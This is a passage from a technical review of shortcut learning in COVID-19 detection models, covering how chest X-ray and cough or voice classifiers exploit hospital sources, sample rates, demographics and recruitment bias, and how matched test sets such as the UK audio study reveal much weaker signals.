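Medical image models usually do worse on new data, whether or not they use shortcuts. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms scored lower on external tests, 24% of them by more than 10%. A small drop is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Drops as large as those in Leeds are much less common, but a change in the patients or labels can contribute to them.

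A model may score lower on another hospital's images because the patients there are harder to diagnose. Pedrosa and colleagues cite a study in which four radiologists read 508 X-rays, with a sensitivity of 55% for images taken within two days of diagnosis and 79% for images taken more than 11 days after it. A model that had learned only real signs of disease might show a similar drop on early cases.

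The two Henry Ford studies may illustrate this. In 2022, the team used a separate network to remove X-rays with no visible abnormality from the training and test sets, reasoning that they contained no information about the disease. The later study apparently kept such X-rays, and its AUCs were two to five points lower, though other changes between the studies could explain part of the difference. A hospital that applied the filter to its patients could not call the result a test for infection, because it would miss infected people with clear lungs.

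If a new hospital's machines lower every score by the same amount, sensitivity at the old threshold falls although the AUC stays the same. Harkness and Dhont used accuracy, precision and sensitivity, which can therefore make a model look worse than it would with an adjusted threshold.

### Training a network to ignore the source

Domain adaptation penalises a network for recognising where an image came from, with the aim of making the features it extracts independent of the source. This fails if each source contains only one class. The source then determines the diagnosis, so features that are independent of the source are also independent of the diagnosis, and the network can only guess. DeGrave and colleagues rule out the method for their datasets for this reason.

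Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, tried a version of it on COVIDx, which they call feature disentanglement. They attached two classifiers to the same features, one for the diagnosis and one for the source, and trained the features to minimise

*L*_diagnosis − λ · *L*_source,

where each *L* measures a classifier's errors and λ sets how much the source counts. The source classifier tries to reduce its own errors, while the minus sign rewards features that make it fail. They started with λ at 10 and lowered it towards 1, so that hiding the source mattered most early in training.

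They compared this with masking the lungs and equalising the histogram, and tested every version on 31,530 X-rays from Chinese hospitals. The table gives the external AUC, averaged over the normal, pneumonia and COVID-19 classes, for each of the three networks that supplied the initial features.

| Initial features from | No remedy | Masked and equalised | Disentangled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
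| Network trained on older chest X-rays | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Network trained on ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COVID-Net | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Disentanglement raised the external AUC by 0.08 to 0.13 on unaltered images. The gain was smaller on masked images, where COVID-Net's features performed slightly worse with disentanglement. The AUC on COVIDx itself fell from 0.96–0.97 to 0.85–0.92 on unaltered images, as expected if the network was relying less on shortcuts.

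Disentanglement could work because source and diagnosis do not match perfectly in COVIDx. The RSNA images include both normal and pneumonia X-rays, so a network can learn to separate those two without using the source. Source is still a strong clue to COVID-19, since 421 of the 449 images from the other four collections show it. Some of the gain on external images may therefore come from telling pneumonia from normal lungs, but this cannot be determined from the averaged AUC.

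The method also did not completely hide the source of the images. The average AUC over the three COVIDx classes was 0.90, so the AUC for COVID-19 was at least 0.70, even if the other two were perfect. Features that separate COVID-19 images from the rest that well must also separate the RSNA images from the other collections, because the two divisions are nearly the same.

### Other training methods

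Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, penalised a network during training whenever a heatmap of its decisions showed it relying on anything outside the lungs. They tested this by adding geometric shapes to the backgrounds of X-rays, with a different shape for each class. An ordinary network had an F1 score of 0.78 when the test images carried the same shapes, 0.43 without them, and 0.20 when the shapes pointed to the wrong class. The penalised network scored 0.78 in all three tests. They report that it also beat every comparison network on real X-rays from outside sources. The penalty covers only the background, so a network could still use differences in contrast or sharpness inside the lungs.

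The images a network is first trained on may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Haynes and co-authors found that networks first trained on chest X-rays lost significantly less performance across datasets than networks first trained on ImageNet, and relied less on areas outside the lungs. Trivedi and colleagues found that ImageNet features did better on outside data. An important difference is that Trivedi and colleagues kept the initial network frozen, while Haynes and co-authors let their networks continue to learn from the COVID-19 images.

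Jabbour and colleagues first trained a whole network to detect pneumonia on data without that bias, then trained only its last layer to detect heart failure on biased data. This greatly reduced the harm from the bias, but it requires a related dataset without the shortcut.

Pedrosa and colleagues trained a network on a mix of public collections. It had an AUC above 0.98 on held-out images from that mix and 0.55–0.84 on other datasets. (Their abstract swaps these figures, which contradicts its own statement that the external scores were lower.) They then blacked out any text on a subset of the X-rays, had two radiologists label these by what was visible in the lungs, and continued training the network on the new labels. The AUCs across datasets rose to 0.61–0.88, and the network focused more on signs of disease. On X-rays from a Portuguese hospital's emergency department, the setting where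 screening would take place, the AUC was still below 0.6.

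## Recording conditions, age and language in cough and voice data

A cough recording also contains information about the room, the phone and the person coughing. If any of these differ between infected and uninfected participants, a model can use the difference as a shortcut, as with X-ray archives, even if no participant appears in both the training and test sets.

### What a phone records besides the cough

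The sample rate is the number of times per second that a device measures the sound wave. A recording holds only frequencies up to half its sample rate, so a file made at 8 kHz contains nothing above 4 kHz. Most models take as input a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time, and a low sample rate leaves the top of it blank. Converting all the files to one rate does not fill the gap. Han and colleagues converted their recordings to 16 kHz, and their network used frequencies up to 7.5 kHz, but a file originally made at 12 kHz would still have had an empty band above 6 kHz.

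Compressed formats such as MP3 save space by discarding part of the sound, often the highest frequencies. Microphones also differ in how strongly they respond to each frequency. *Uncertainty-Aware COVID-19 Detection from Imbalanced Sound Data* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2021) scaled every recording to the same peak loudness to remove differences between devices. This evens out the volume but doesn't remove the effects of a microphone's other characteristics.

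Background noise can reveal where a recording was made. Coppock and colleagues suggest in a 2021 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health* that infected people may be more likely to record themselves indoors, perhaps in a medical setting, and uninfected people outdoors or at work. Akman, Coppock and colleagues (2021) give the sounds of a hospital or an intensive care unit as an example in *Evaluating the COVID-19 Identification ResNet (CIdeR)*. A voice also reveals the speaker's language and, roughly, their age and sex.

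Most volunteers already knew their test result when they made the recording. Akman and colleagues suggest that people who knew they were infected may have sounded more afraid, and models can recognise fear in speech. In *Bias and privacy in AI's cough-based COVID-19 recognition*, however, Perez-Espinosa and colleagues call the evidence that coughs reveal emotion inconclusive. To avoid the problem, Akman and colleagues recommend recording people when they take the PCR test, before anyone knows the result.

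### The low-rate recordings in the ComParE challenge

The 2021 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge (ComParE), a competition at the speech-research conference Interspeech, included two COVID-19 tasks, one on coughs and one on speech, both using recordings from the Cambridge app. The organisers put all of each participant's recordings in the same data split and withheld the test labels. Nineteen teams submitted predictions, with up to five attempts each. The best cough entry reached an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 75.9%, slightly above the organisers' baseline, and no team beat the speech baseline of 72.1%.

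Coppock, Akman and colleagues (2023), in *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges*, describe a flaw they found only after the competition. Early versions of the app accepted recordings with a low sample rate. In the same period, users could have read the survey's label for a negative result as either "tested negative" or "not tested". The organisers therefore left out all the negatives from that period but kept the positives. Because the app later stopped accepting low-rate recordings, every recording below 12 kHz in the challenge came from someone who had reported a positive test.

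There were 30 of these recordings in the cough task and 37 in the speech task. Coppock and colleagues give these counts for the challenge, without separate figures for the test sets. The set sizes in the preprint of the summary (Coppock, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2022) suggest that the counts cover the whole challenge. Thirty recordings would be 19% of the 158 positives in the whole cough task but 77% of the 39 in its test set. If all 30 had been in the test set, a rule using only the sample rate would have had a UAR of 88% there, far above the winning entry.

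Most teams' models labelled every low-rate test recording as positive. When the organisers removed these recordings from the test sets, the UAR fell from 73.8% to 68.6% for their cough baseline and from 72.1% to 70.9% for their speech baseline. All the removed recordings were positive, so specificity stayed the same and sensitivity must have fallen by twice as much as the UAR, about 10 percentage points for coughs and 2 for speech.

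The drop may not capture the full effect of the flaw, because the organisers removed the low-rate recordings from the test sets but did not retrain the baselines without them. The remaining scores could be too low if the shortcut kept the models from learning real signs of disease, or too high because other differences between the classes remained. All the negatives, for example, dated from summer 2020. Flu and similar illnesses are less common in summer, so respiratory symptoms would predict COVID-19 better in this dataset than in ordinary life.

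The organisers had not told the teams where each recording came from, which made the flaw harder to find. Comparing the teams' predictions would not have exposed it, since their models mostly made the same mistakes. Combining the best submissions by majority vote improved the UAR by only 0.3 points for coughs and 0.8 for speech.

### Biased datasets built on purpose

In their other experiments with flawed data, Han and colleagues kept training and test participants separate but changed who was in each class. Each dataset again had 500 infected and 500 uninfected people, with 100 of each in the test set. They trained the same network on coughs, breathing and speech.

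The last column of the table shows how well a model could do on each test set by using only the added trait. The values come from applying the formula for partly mixed archives, (1 + *p* − *q*)/2, to the number of test samples in each group.

| Data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC from the trait alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sex, age and language in both classes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 | About 0.5 |
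| 85% of negatives female | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All negatives aged 40 or over | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| All negatives aged 16–39 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Many positives Italian speakers, few negatives | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

With these biases, a model given only a person's sex, age group or language could match or beat the AUC of 0.71 that the network achieved on balanced data. Each AUC has a 95% interval of about ±0.05, so the increases for sex and language could be due to chance. The results within each group are better evidence of what the network learned.

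In the sex-biased dataset, the AUC was 0.62 among men and 0.66 among women. The overall AUC was higher, at 0.75, because it also included comparisons between infected men and uninfected women, whom the network could tell apart by sex. The network correctly classified 93% of the samples from uninfected women as negative but detected only 23% of those from infected women. A screening tool with this flaw would miss most infected women, although its overall AUC would be slightly higher than the balanced model's.

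The pattern was even clearer in the language experiment. In the test set, 48 of the 100 infected people spoke Italian, but only two of the 100 uninfected people did. The network flagged as infected 98% of the samples from infected Italian speakers and all six samples from the two uninfected ones. Among English speakers, its sensitivity was 25% and its AUC was 0.61.

Han and colleagues also repeated the language test for each type of sound. The AUC for speech alone was 0.77 with the language bias and 0.61 on balanced data. The bias did not raise the AUC for coughs (0.64, against 0.66 on balanced data) or breathing (0.55, against 0.62). This suggests that the network was recognising the language, which can be heard when people read a sentence aloud but hardly at all when they cough. A dataset of only coughs is therefore less exposed to this shortcut, though its recordings can still differ by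 country in other ways, such as the phones people use.

Age bias raised the AUC to 0.80 when all the negatives were 40 or over, but lowered it to 0.65 when they were all 16–39. In the second case, a model could have reached 0.73 using age alone, so the network did not fully use the shortcut. One possible reason is that the balanced model also did worst on people aged 16–39, with an AUC of 0.65. Researchers who check for bias only when a score looks too good will therefore miss cases like the second.

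### Transfer between datasets

Akman and colleagues tested whether a model trained on one cough dataset works on another. They used CIdeR, a network they had designed for cough and breathing recordings, and three datasets: one from DiCOVA, a challenge built on part of Coswara; the ComParE cough task; and COUGHVID. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | DiCOVA test | ComParE test | COUGHVID test |
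|---|---|---|---|
| DiCOVA | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| ComParE | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| COUGHVID | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| All three | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

No model did much better than guessing on a dataset it had not trained on. A model trained on all three datasets together scored lower on each test set than the model trained only on the matching dataset.

The results for DiCOVA and ComParE are the most informative. Both datasets contain deliberate coughs and rely on participants' reports of their own status. The network did fairly well within each, yet what it learned from one was almost useless on the other. The COUGHVID results are harder to interpret. Experts labelled its recordings without a clinical test, and the network reached only 0.57 even within that dataset. Poor labels could explain why models trained elsewhere did badly on it.

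A 2025 study by Islam and co-authors shows a larger gap. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection* (de Brito, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives the study's AUCs as 0.92 within Coswara and 0.93 within COUGHVID, but 0.53 and 0.57 when models were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. De Brito and colleagues found no mention of balancing by age or sex in the study, and suspected that the models had learned to recognise demographic groups. Islam and co-authors also used SMOTE, which could have raised the scores within each dataset if they applied it before splitting the data.

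To remove age and sex as cues, de Brito and colleagues matched each infected group of a given age and sex with an equal number of randomly selected healthy people of the same age and sex, where there were enough. They then trained Audio-MAE, a network pretrained on about two million general audio clips, and three older convolutional networks (CNNs).

| Training data | Test data | Islam and co-authors | Audio-MAE, balanced | CNNs, balanced |
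|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coswara | Coswara | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.33–0.75 |
| COUGHVID | COUGHVID | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Coswara | COUGHVID | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58–0.68 |
| COUGHVID | Coswara | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43–0.50 |

The CNN results are erratic. CNN10 labelled every Coswara test recording as negative and had an AUC of 0.33 there, but it also had the best transfer score, 0.68. According to the published counts, de Brito and colleagues tested Audio-MAE on 258 Coswara recordings, 53% of them positive, but the CNNs on only 152, 35% of them positive. The CNN test set does not match the balanced data they describe, and because the two test sets differ, the results for Audio-MAE and the CNNs are not directly comparable.

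### Whether balancing explains the lower scores

The difference between 0.92 and 0.82 on Coswara does not measure the effect of balancing, because the two teams also used different models, features and ways of preparing the data. As a control, De Brito and colleagues trained Audio-MAE on the unbalanced versions of both datasets. Its AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.85 on Coswara and from 0.60 to 0.63 on COUGHVID. They attribute the increase to demographic shortcuts.

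The control does not isolate that effect, because balancing removed most of the healthy recordings and so also made the datasets smaller. The Coswara data shrank from 2,083 people to 1,219, and the COUGHVID data from about 15,500 recordings to 2,160. The extra training data in the unbalanced sets could account for a gain of 0.03, and de Brito and colleagues blame the small size of the balanced datasets for some of Audio-MAE's modest scores. A fairer control would have trained a model on a random sample of the unbalanced data, with the same size and share of positives as the balanced set, and tested both models on the same people.

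The gain is also small enough that it could be due to chance. The Coswara test set has 136 positive and 122 negative recordings, so a standard formula puts the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.82 at about ±0.05. The interval for COUGHVID is about as wide.

Balancing was also incomplete in Coswara, because there were too few healthy older people. The balanced data still had 94 infected and 40 healthy people aged 60 or over, and 43 infected and 30 healthy women aged 50–59. The remaining age imbalance is a weak cue, since labelling everyone aged 60 or over as infected would give an AUC of only about 0.54. It cannot explain a score of 0.82, which must come from some other difference between the classes. That difference could be the disease, the symptoms, the phones or the rooms.

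Age and sex therefore probably account for only a small part of the high scores on Coswara and COUGHVID. Even if demographic shortcuts caused the whole increase in the control, that increase was 0.03, while the models lost 0.35 or more when Islam and co-authors tested them on the other dataset.

### Evidence on devices from tuberculosis

The best measurement of how much the recording device matters comes from tuberculosis research. Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, used a Zambian dataset in which researchers had often recorded participants on several of four devices (three phones and an audio recorder) at once. The people, illness and sites were nearly the same for each device, so a difference in scores mostly reflects the device.

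Models trained on one device generally did worse on the others. When tested on the audio recorder, models trained on a single phone had AUCs of 0.66, 0.68 and 0.73 (average 0.69), while training on all three phones gave 0.73. The three phones recorded nearly the same people, so the gain did not come from more participants. Multi-device training also did better when the researchers cut the combined data to the size of a single phone's. However, training on all three phones beat the best single phone by less than 0.01, so choosing the right phone mattered about as much as using several.

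The team also examined CODA, a dataset in which both the share of participants with tuberculosis and the recording devices varied by country. They trained a network similar to the best entry in an earlier competition. For each 10-point increase in a country's share of tuberculosis cases, the average score of its uninfected participants rose by 12 points, and this share accounted for 95% of the variation in the averages. The network was apparently estimating how common tuberculosis was where each recording was made. With a single threshold for all countries, it would flag nearly everyone from a high-prevalence country.

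Four changes made together reduced the slope from 1.20 to 0.33: balancing the training data by country as well as diagnosis, removing frequencies above 8 kHz, cutting the recordings down to the coughs, and using a different network. The experiment does not show which of them helped.

A simple model that used age, sex, HIV status, symptoms and a few other clinical facts transferred better than most of the cough models. Trained in Zambia, it had an AUC of 0.75 there and 0.65–0.66 on two other datasets. The best cough network trained in Zambia had a similar AUC there (0.76), but only 0.58 on CODA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in recording conditions are probably a bigger problem than differences between the patients. The comparison supports this but cannot prove it, because the sound of a tuberculosis cough might vary more between populations than the clinical facts do. These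 experiments are about tuberculosis, but phones and microphones affect a COVID-19 cough in the same way.

### The critique of sound-based detection and the signal that remains

In a 2021 comment subtitled "seven grains of salt", Coppock and colleagues collected the objections to this research. Four concern the cues described above: background noise, participants' knowledge of their status, differences in health, region, ethnicity and income, and overlap between the people in the training and test sets. Another is that a model may separate healthy people from sick ones without detecting COVID-19 specifically. The last two are that most datasets rely on self-reported results, often without recording the type of test, and that few teams release their code or data.

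Perez-Espinosa and colleagues answered that their dataset avoided several of these problems because health staff had supervised the participants at test centres and a PCR test had confirmed each label. In their reply of the same title, Coppock and colleagues agreed that it was one of the better datasets and noted that the participants had not known their results, but they still did not consider it completely free of the seven problems.

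The critics accept in their comment that COVID-19 appears to produce identifiable features in speech, coughs and breathing. The results after correction point to a moderate signal. Han and colleagues' balanced model still had an AUC of 0.71 (interval 0.65–0.77), and the ComParE baselines had a UAR of about 70% without the low-rate recordings. Coppock and colleagues conclude in their summary of the challenge that a signal exists but its nature is an open question.

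Neither result rules out remaining bias. Han and colleagues did not match participants by phone, accent, ethnicity or symptoms, and 84% of their infected participants reported symptoms, compared with 49% of the uninfected ones.

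## Recruitment by symptoms and the UK audio study

Symptoms are harder to balance than age or language because they influence who takes a test. During the pandemic, someone with a new cough was far more likely than a healthy person to have a PCR result, and so to join a study that required one. If a study recruits its uninfected participants another way, such as through a random survey, most of them will feel well. A model can then separate infected from uninfected participants by detecting a sore throat or a blocked nose, whatever caused it. This is recruitment bias, a link between infection and other traits that arises from who enrolled.

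The best measurements of this bias come from a UK government study. In early 2021, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) began collecting recordings so that independent researchers could check published claims about detecting COVID-19 from coughs and voices. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Statistical Society helped design the analysis and carried it out.

### Two routes into the study

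UKHSA invited people to take part if they had just been tested through one of two existing schemes. REACT-1 tested a random sample of people from National Health Service records to estimate how common infection was. NHS Test and Trace, the public testing service, advised people to take a PCR test if they had symptoms, had been in contact with a case, or had a positive rapid test. A random survey finds few infections, so UKHSA also recruited through Test and Trace to add more infected participants. According to Budd and colleagues, UKHSA at first mainly invited people who had tested positive.

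In *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022) counted the participants who had joined by 29 November 2021 and had complete data:

| Recruitment route | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

A rule that labelled everyone from Test and Trace as infected would have a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 96%. An audio model is not given a participant's recruitment route, but people recruited by different routes may sound different. In this sample, 97% of infected participants reported symptoms, compared with 23% of uninfected participants. The median age of infected participants was 12 years lower. Test and Trace participants were also especially likely to know their result when they made the recording.

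### How enrolment strengthens the link between symptoms and infection

Infection causes symptoms, so the two are correlated in any population, but the correlation was much stronger among the study's participants. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) compares the participants with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected, and 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66 among participants and 0.15 in that population. The last column of the table divides each group's share of the study by its share of the population.

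| Group | General population | Study participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 1.3% | 33.4% | 26 |
| Infected, no symptoms | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| Not infected, with symptoms | 19.6% | 17.5% | 0.9 |
| Not infected, no symptoms | 78.4% | 47.8% | 0.6 |

The study greatly over-represented only one group, infected people with symptoms. The odds of having symptoms were about 70 times higher for infected participants than for uninfected participants, compared with about seven times higher in the general population.

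Coppock and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram. Infection causes symptoms and may also cause an acoustic signature, a change in the sound of a cough or voice that the person would not notice. Both the symptoms and the signature affect the recording. Infection and symptoms both affect whether a person enrols, which makes enrolment a collider, a shared effect of two causes.

Studying only people who share an effect can create a link between its causes. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which people who exercise little are more likely to use a COVID-19 phone app, and so are people with symptoms or a recent contact. App users who exercise a lot are then more likely to have joined because of symptoms or a contact, so among app users, exercise will seem to raise the risk of infection even if it has no effect.

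Enrolment in the UK study strengthened the existing link between symptoms and infection. Selecting people by symptoms alone would not have changed the odds ratio of seven, because it would have multiplied the numbers of infected and uninfected people with symptoms by the same factor. The ratio rose because enrolment depended on the combination of symptoms and test result. People with a cough were likely to be invited through Test and Trace if they tested positive, but usually not if they tested negative.

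A model can learn traits such as age, which infection does not cause but which differ between the groups because of recruitment. It can also learn real effects of infection, such as a cough, that predict infection far better among the participants than they would elsewhere. The answer to "do you have any symptoms?" predicts infection with an AUC of 0.85 among the participants and 0.73 in the general population.

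### The design of the UK study

Participants made four recordings on their own phones or computers. They read out "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and coughed three times in a row. UKHSA kept only one submission per person, which largely prevents the overlap between training and test participants that affected smaller datasets. After the researchers removed records with missing data, unreliable laboratory results or other problems, 67,842 people remained, and 23,514 of them had a positive PCR test.

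Coppock and colleagues wrote the analysis plan and chose the training and test sets in advance, so they could not pick a favourable comparison after seeing the scores. They trained three models. The simplest was a linear support vector machine that used 6,373 standard measurements of each recording. The second was a ResNet-50 network that also estimates its own uncertainty. The third, SSAST, is a transformer pretrained on about two million unlabelled audio clips.

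Pigoli and colleagues wanted some of the test sets to be difficult. For the designed test set, they held back several randomly chosen first languages and ethnic groups, all infected people from Birmingham and Sheffield, and all uninfected people from Leeds and Cornwall. They also over-represented older infected people and younger uninfected people, who were rare in the data. Another test set contained only people who joined after 29 November 2021.

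To address recruitment bias, the team built a matched test set from the designed test set. They grouped people who had the same recruitment route, sex and ten-year age band, and who gave the same answers to six yes-or-no questions about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom at all. Within each group they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. From a group with 30 infected and 12 uninfected people, for example, they would keep all 12 uninfected people and a random 12 of the infected. Someone who knew only these traits could then do no better than guess who was infected.

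### Scores before and after matching

The table gives the AUCs for SSAST. The first row uses a random split of all the data. For the other rows, the model trained on the 25,897 people left after the designed test set was removed.

| Test set | People | Spoken sentence | Three coughs | Single cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,177 | 0.846 | 0.809 | 0.790 |
| Designed | 11,121 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.742 |
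| Later participants | 30,824 | 0.818 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Matched | 1,814 | 0.619 | 0.577 | 0.561 |
| Later participants, matched | 4,196 | 0.621 | 0.569 | 0.559 |

On a random split, the sentence model reached an AUC of 0.846, typical of the 93 earlier papers the team had found. After matching, its AUC fell to 0.619 (95% interval 0.594 to 0.644), about a third of its original margin over the chance level of 0.5. A model given a single cough, which many proposed screening apps rely on, did little better than chance.

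The designed and later test sets contained unfamiliar accents, places and dates, but they did not reveal the problem because most of their infected participants still had symptoms and most of their uninfected participants did not.

Pigoli and colleagues put every uninfected person from Test and Trace into the designed test set, along with the infected people from REACT-1. This made the test harder, but the recruitment route almost determined the label in the remaining training set, so models could learn to predict the route instead of infection. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*, measured an AUC of 0.997 for predicting infection from the route alone in that training set and 0.50 in the matched data. They point out that this does not prove that audio models use the route.

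Coppock and colleagues therefore also trained SSAST on a matched training set of 5,198 people. It reached 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on the later matched one, so there was no clear gain. This result is not conclusive, because the matched training set was much smaller and the team did not match it on recruitment route. The designed test set had left few people in the training data who could have served as matches.

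The low score does not seem to come from one weak model, since all three models scored between 0.596 and 0.623 on the sentence recordings in the matched test set. It does not come from a few unusual groups of participants either. Coppock and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for the 88 largest matched groups, and the confidence interval included 0.62 in 84 of them.

### What explains the remaining 0.62

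An AUC of 0.62 could reflect a real acoustic signature or traits that the team did not match. The questionnaire covered some of those traits. Pigoli and colleagues trained a simple classifier on participants' answers and personal details, without audio, and compared it with the support vector machine.

| Input | Random split | Designed test set | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
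| Answers and personal details | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The second classifier scored above 0.50 on the matched set, so matching had not removed all the useful information from the answers. The classifier probably used symptoms that the team had not matched individually, such as fever, fatigue and loss of smell. Fever and fatigue may also change how a person reads a sentence, so they may account for part of the audio model's score of 0.60.

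Other possible confounders, such as the participant's phone, room and mood, were never in the data.

Coppock and colleagues tried two ways of detecting such confounders. In the first, they reduced every recording to 14 numbers that captured the main variation among uninfected people, and trained a classifier on those. They reasoned that the classifier's correct predictions must be due to confounding, because the 14 numbers should contain no trace of a COVID-19 signature. When they removed the correctly classified recordings from the matched test set, SSAST's UAR fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

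*Unsound foundations*, Coppock's doctoral thesis, describes this as a fall to random performance. The fall is weaker evidence than it sounds. The same cases tend to be easy for different classifiers, so removing those that one gets right also removes many that another would get right. The score would probably fall somewhat even if the signal were real. The team compared the result with removing cases at random, but random removal does not target the easy cases.

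In the second method, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person, which should erase any sound specific to COVID-19. The support vector machine's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55 instead of to 0.50, the level expected by chance, and the team attributes the remaining 0.05 to unmeasured confounding. But the classifier could still be using a real effect of the disease. If COVID-19 makes people hoarse, the replacement recordings would be hoarse too, since hoarseness is also common in people with colds. The team calls the results of these tests inconclusive.

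### Audio against a questionnaire

Matching shows whether audio adds anything to a person's own account of their symptoms, but not how well a model would work in use, because 93% of the people in the matched test set had symptoms. To estimate this, Coppock and colleagues drew a test set resembling the general population from the designed test set and the later participants. In it, 65% of the infected people had symptoms, the infected and uninfected groups had the same age distribution, and there were equal numbers of men and women. The share of uninfected people with symptoms varies with the season, so they tried three values for it.

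The researchers compared SSAST on the spoken sentence with two other classifiers. One used only symptoms, health conditions and personal details, and the other combined these with SSAST's score.

| Uninfected people with symptoms | Audio | Questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The questionnaire beat the audio model at all three levels. At the 20% level, even the single question about having any symptoms has an AUC of (1 + 0.65 − 0.20)/2 = 0.725, close to the audio model's 0.733.

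Combining the audio and questionnaire classifiers raised the AUC by 0.03 over the questionnaire alone. The gain is far too large to be chance and seems to conflict with the paper's title, but it could have come from several sources besides an acoustic signature. The questionnaire classifier had no information about fever or loss of smell, two of the main symptoms for which people sought tests, so the audio may have supplied some of the missing information. The team also does not list recruitment route among the traits it balanced in this test set. If most infected people still came from Test and Trace and most uninfected people from REACT-1, any audible difference between the two routes would have helped the audio model.

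Coppock and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Cambridge app recordings that Han and colleagues had used, and the questionnaire's lead over audio was wider. On that test set of 200 people, a symptoms classifier had an AUC of 0.81, SSAST had 0.68 on coughs, and Han and colleagues' own network had 0.66. On a version resampled to resemble a general population in which 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, the symptoms classifier scored 0.79 and SSAST 0.68. The Cambridge questionnaire did include fever and loss of smell or taste, which may explain the wider lead. Both datasets relied on volunteers, so the replication does not rule out biases they share.

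### When a small gain is worth having

Whether an increase of 0.03 in AUC matters depends on what people do with the result. Coppock and colleagues calculate the expected utility of a test, the average benefit per person tested:

*EU* = π[(*u*_TP − *u*_FN) × sensitivity + *u*_FN] + (1 − π)[(*u*_TN − *u*_FP) × specificity + *u*_FP].

Here π is the share of tested people who are infected, and each *u* is the value of one outcome: a true positive (TP), false negative (FN), true negative (TN) or false positive (FP). They measure value in infections prevented. A true positive is worth *R* − ε, where *R* is the number of people the infected person would otherwise have infected and ε is the cost of isolating. A false positive is worth −ε, and a true negative is worth 0. A false negative is worth −δ, where δ is the number of extra infections caused by false reassurance. If δ is 0, the formula becomes

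*EU* = π(*R* − ε) × sensitivity − (1 − π)ε × (1 − specificity).

In Coppock and colleagues' illustrative population, asking whether people have any symptoms has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. With *R* = 1 and ε = 0.02, two of the values they use, and 2% of people infected, the question's expected utility is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.65 − 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0088, or about 88 infections prevented per 10,000 people tested.

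If adding audio raised the sensitivity to 70% at the same specificity, the AUC of a yes-or-no test would rise by 0.025, close to the gain in the study. The added audio would prevent about ten more infections per 10,000 tests, or roughly 1,000 per million. That could be worthwhile for a free app that millions of people used every week.

The answer changes if isolation is more harmful. With ε = 0.2, the other value in the paper, the symptom question has an expected utility of −0.029, so using it is worse than not testing anyone. Increasing its sensitivity to 70% only raises the utility to −0.028. A useful test would have to produce very few false alarms. For example, a test with 20% sensitivity would have a slightly positive expected utility at 99% specificity but a slightly negative one at 98%. For a yes-or-no test, that one-point difference in specificity changes the AUC by only 0.005.

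AUC is therefore a poor guide to whether audio is worth adding. Coppock and colleagues plotted the best achievable utility for infection rates up to 5% and found that the questionnaire alone was better under some conditions and the questionnaire with audio was better under others.

### Does matching remove too much?

COVID-19 can cause a cough, but matching participants on cough prevents a model from scoring higher by detecting it. The matched AUC of 0.62 therefore understates how much information about infection the recording contains. This is not a flaw if people can report their own symptoms, because a model that only detects those symptoms adds nothing. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as passive monitoring or situations in which people have reasons to give false answers. For those uses, the AUC of 0.73 in the simulated general population is more relevant, although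 recruitment bias may have raised it.

Matching also makes the results less precise, because it cut the designed test set from 11,121 people to 1,814. Only 3.5% of those, about 63 people, were infected but had no symptoms. An audio test would be most valuable for this group, since a questionnaire cannot find them, but 63 people are too few to show much about how well a model detects such cases.

Errors in the labels could also hide some signal. Budd and colleagues note that PCR can detect the virus long after a person has stopped being infectious, and they cite a pooled estimate of 94% for its sensitivity. Some participants who were labelled positive may no longer have had any audible effects of infection. This would lower the scores, but probably not by enough to explain the fall from 0.85 to 0.62, because both tests used the same kind of label.

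### Regressing confounders out

Researchers who don't want to discard participants' data often use confound regression instead. For each feature, such as the average pitch of a recording, they fit a linear regression that predicts the feature from the confounders. They subtract the prediction and train the model on what is left. This can leak information about the label into the features.

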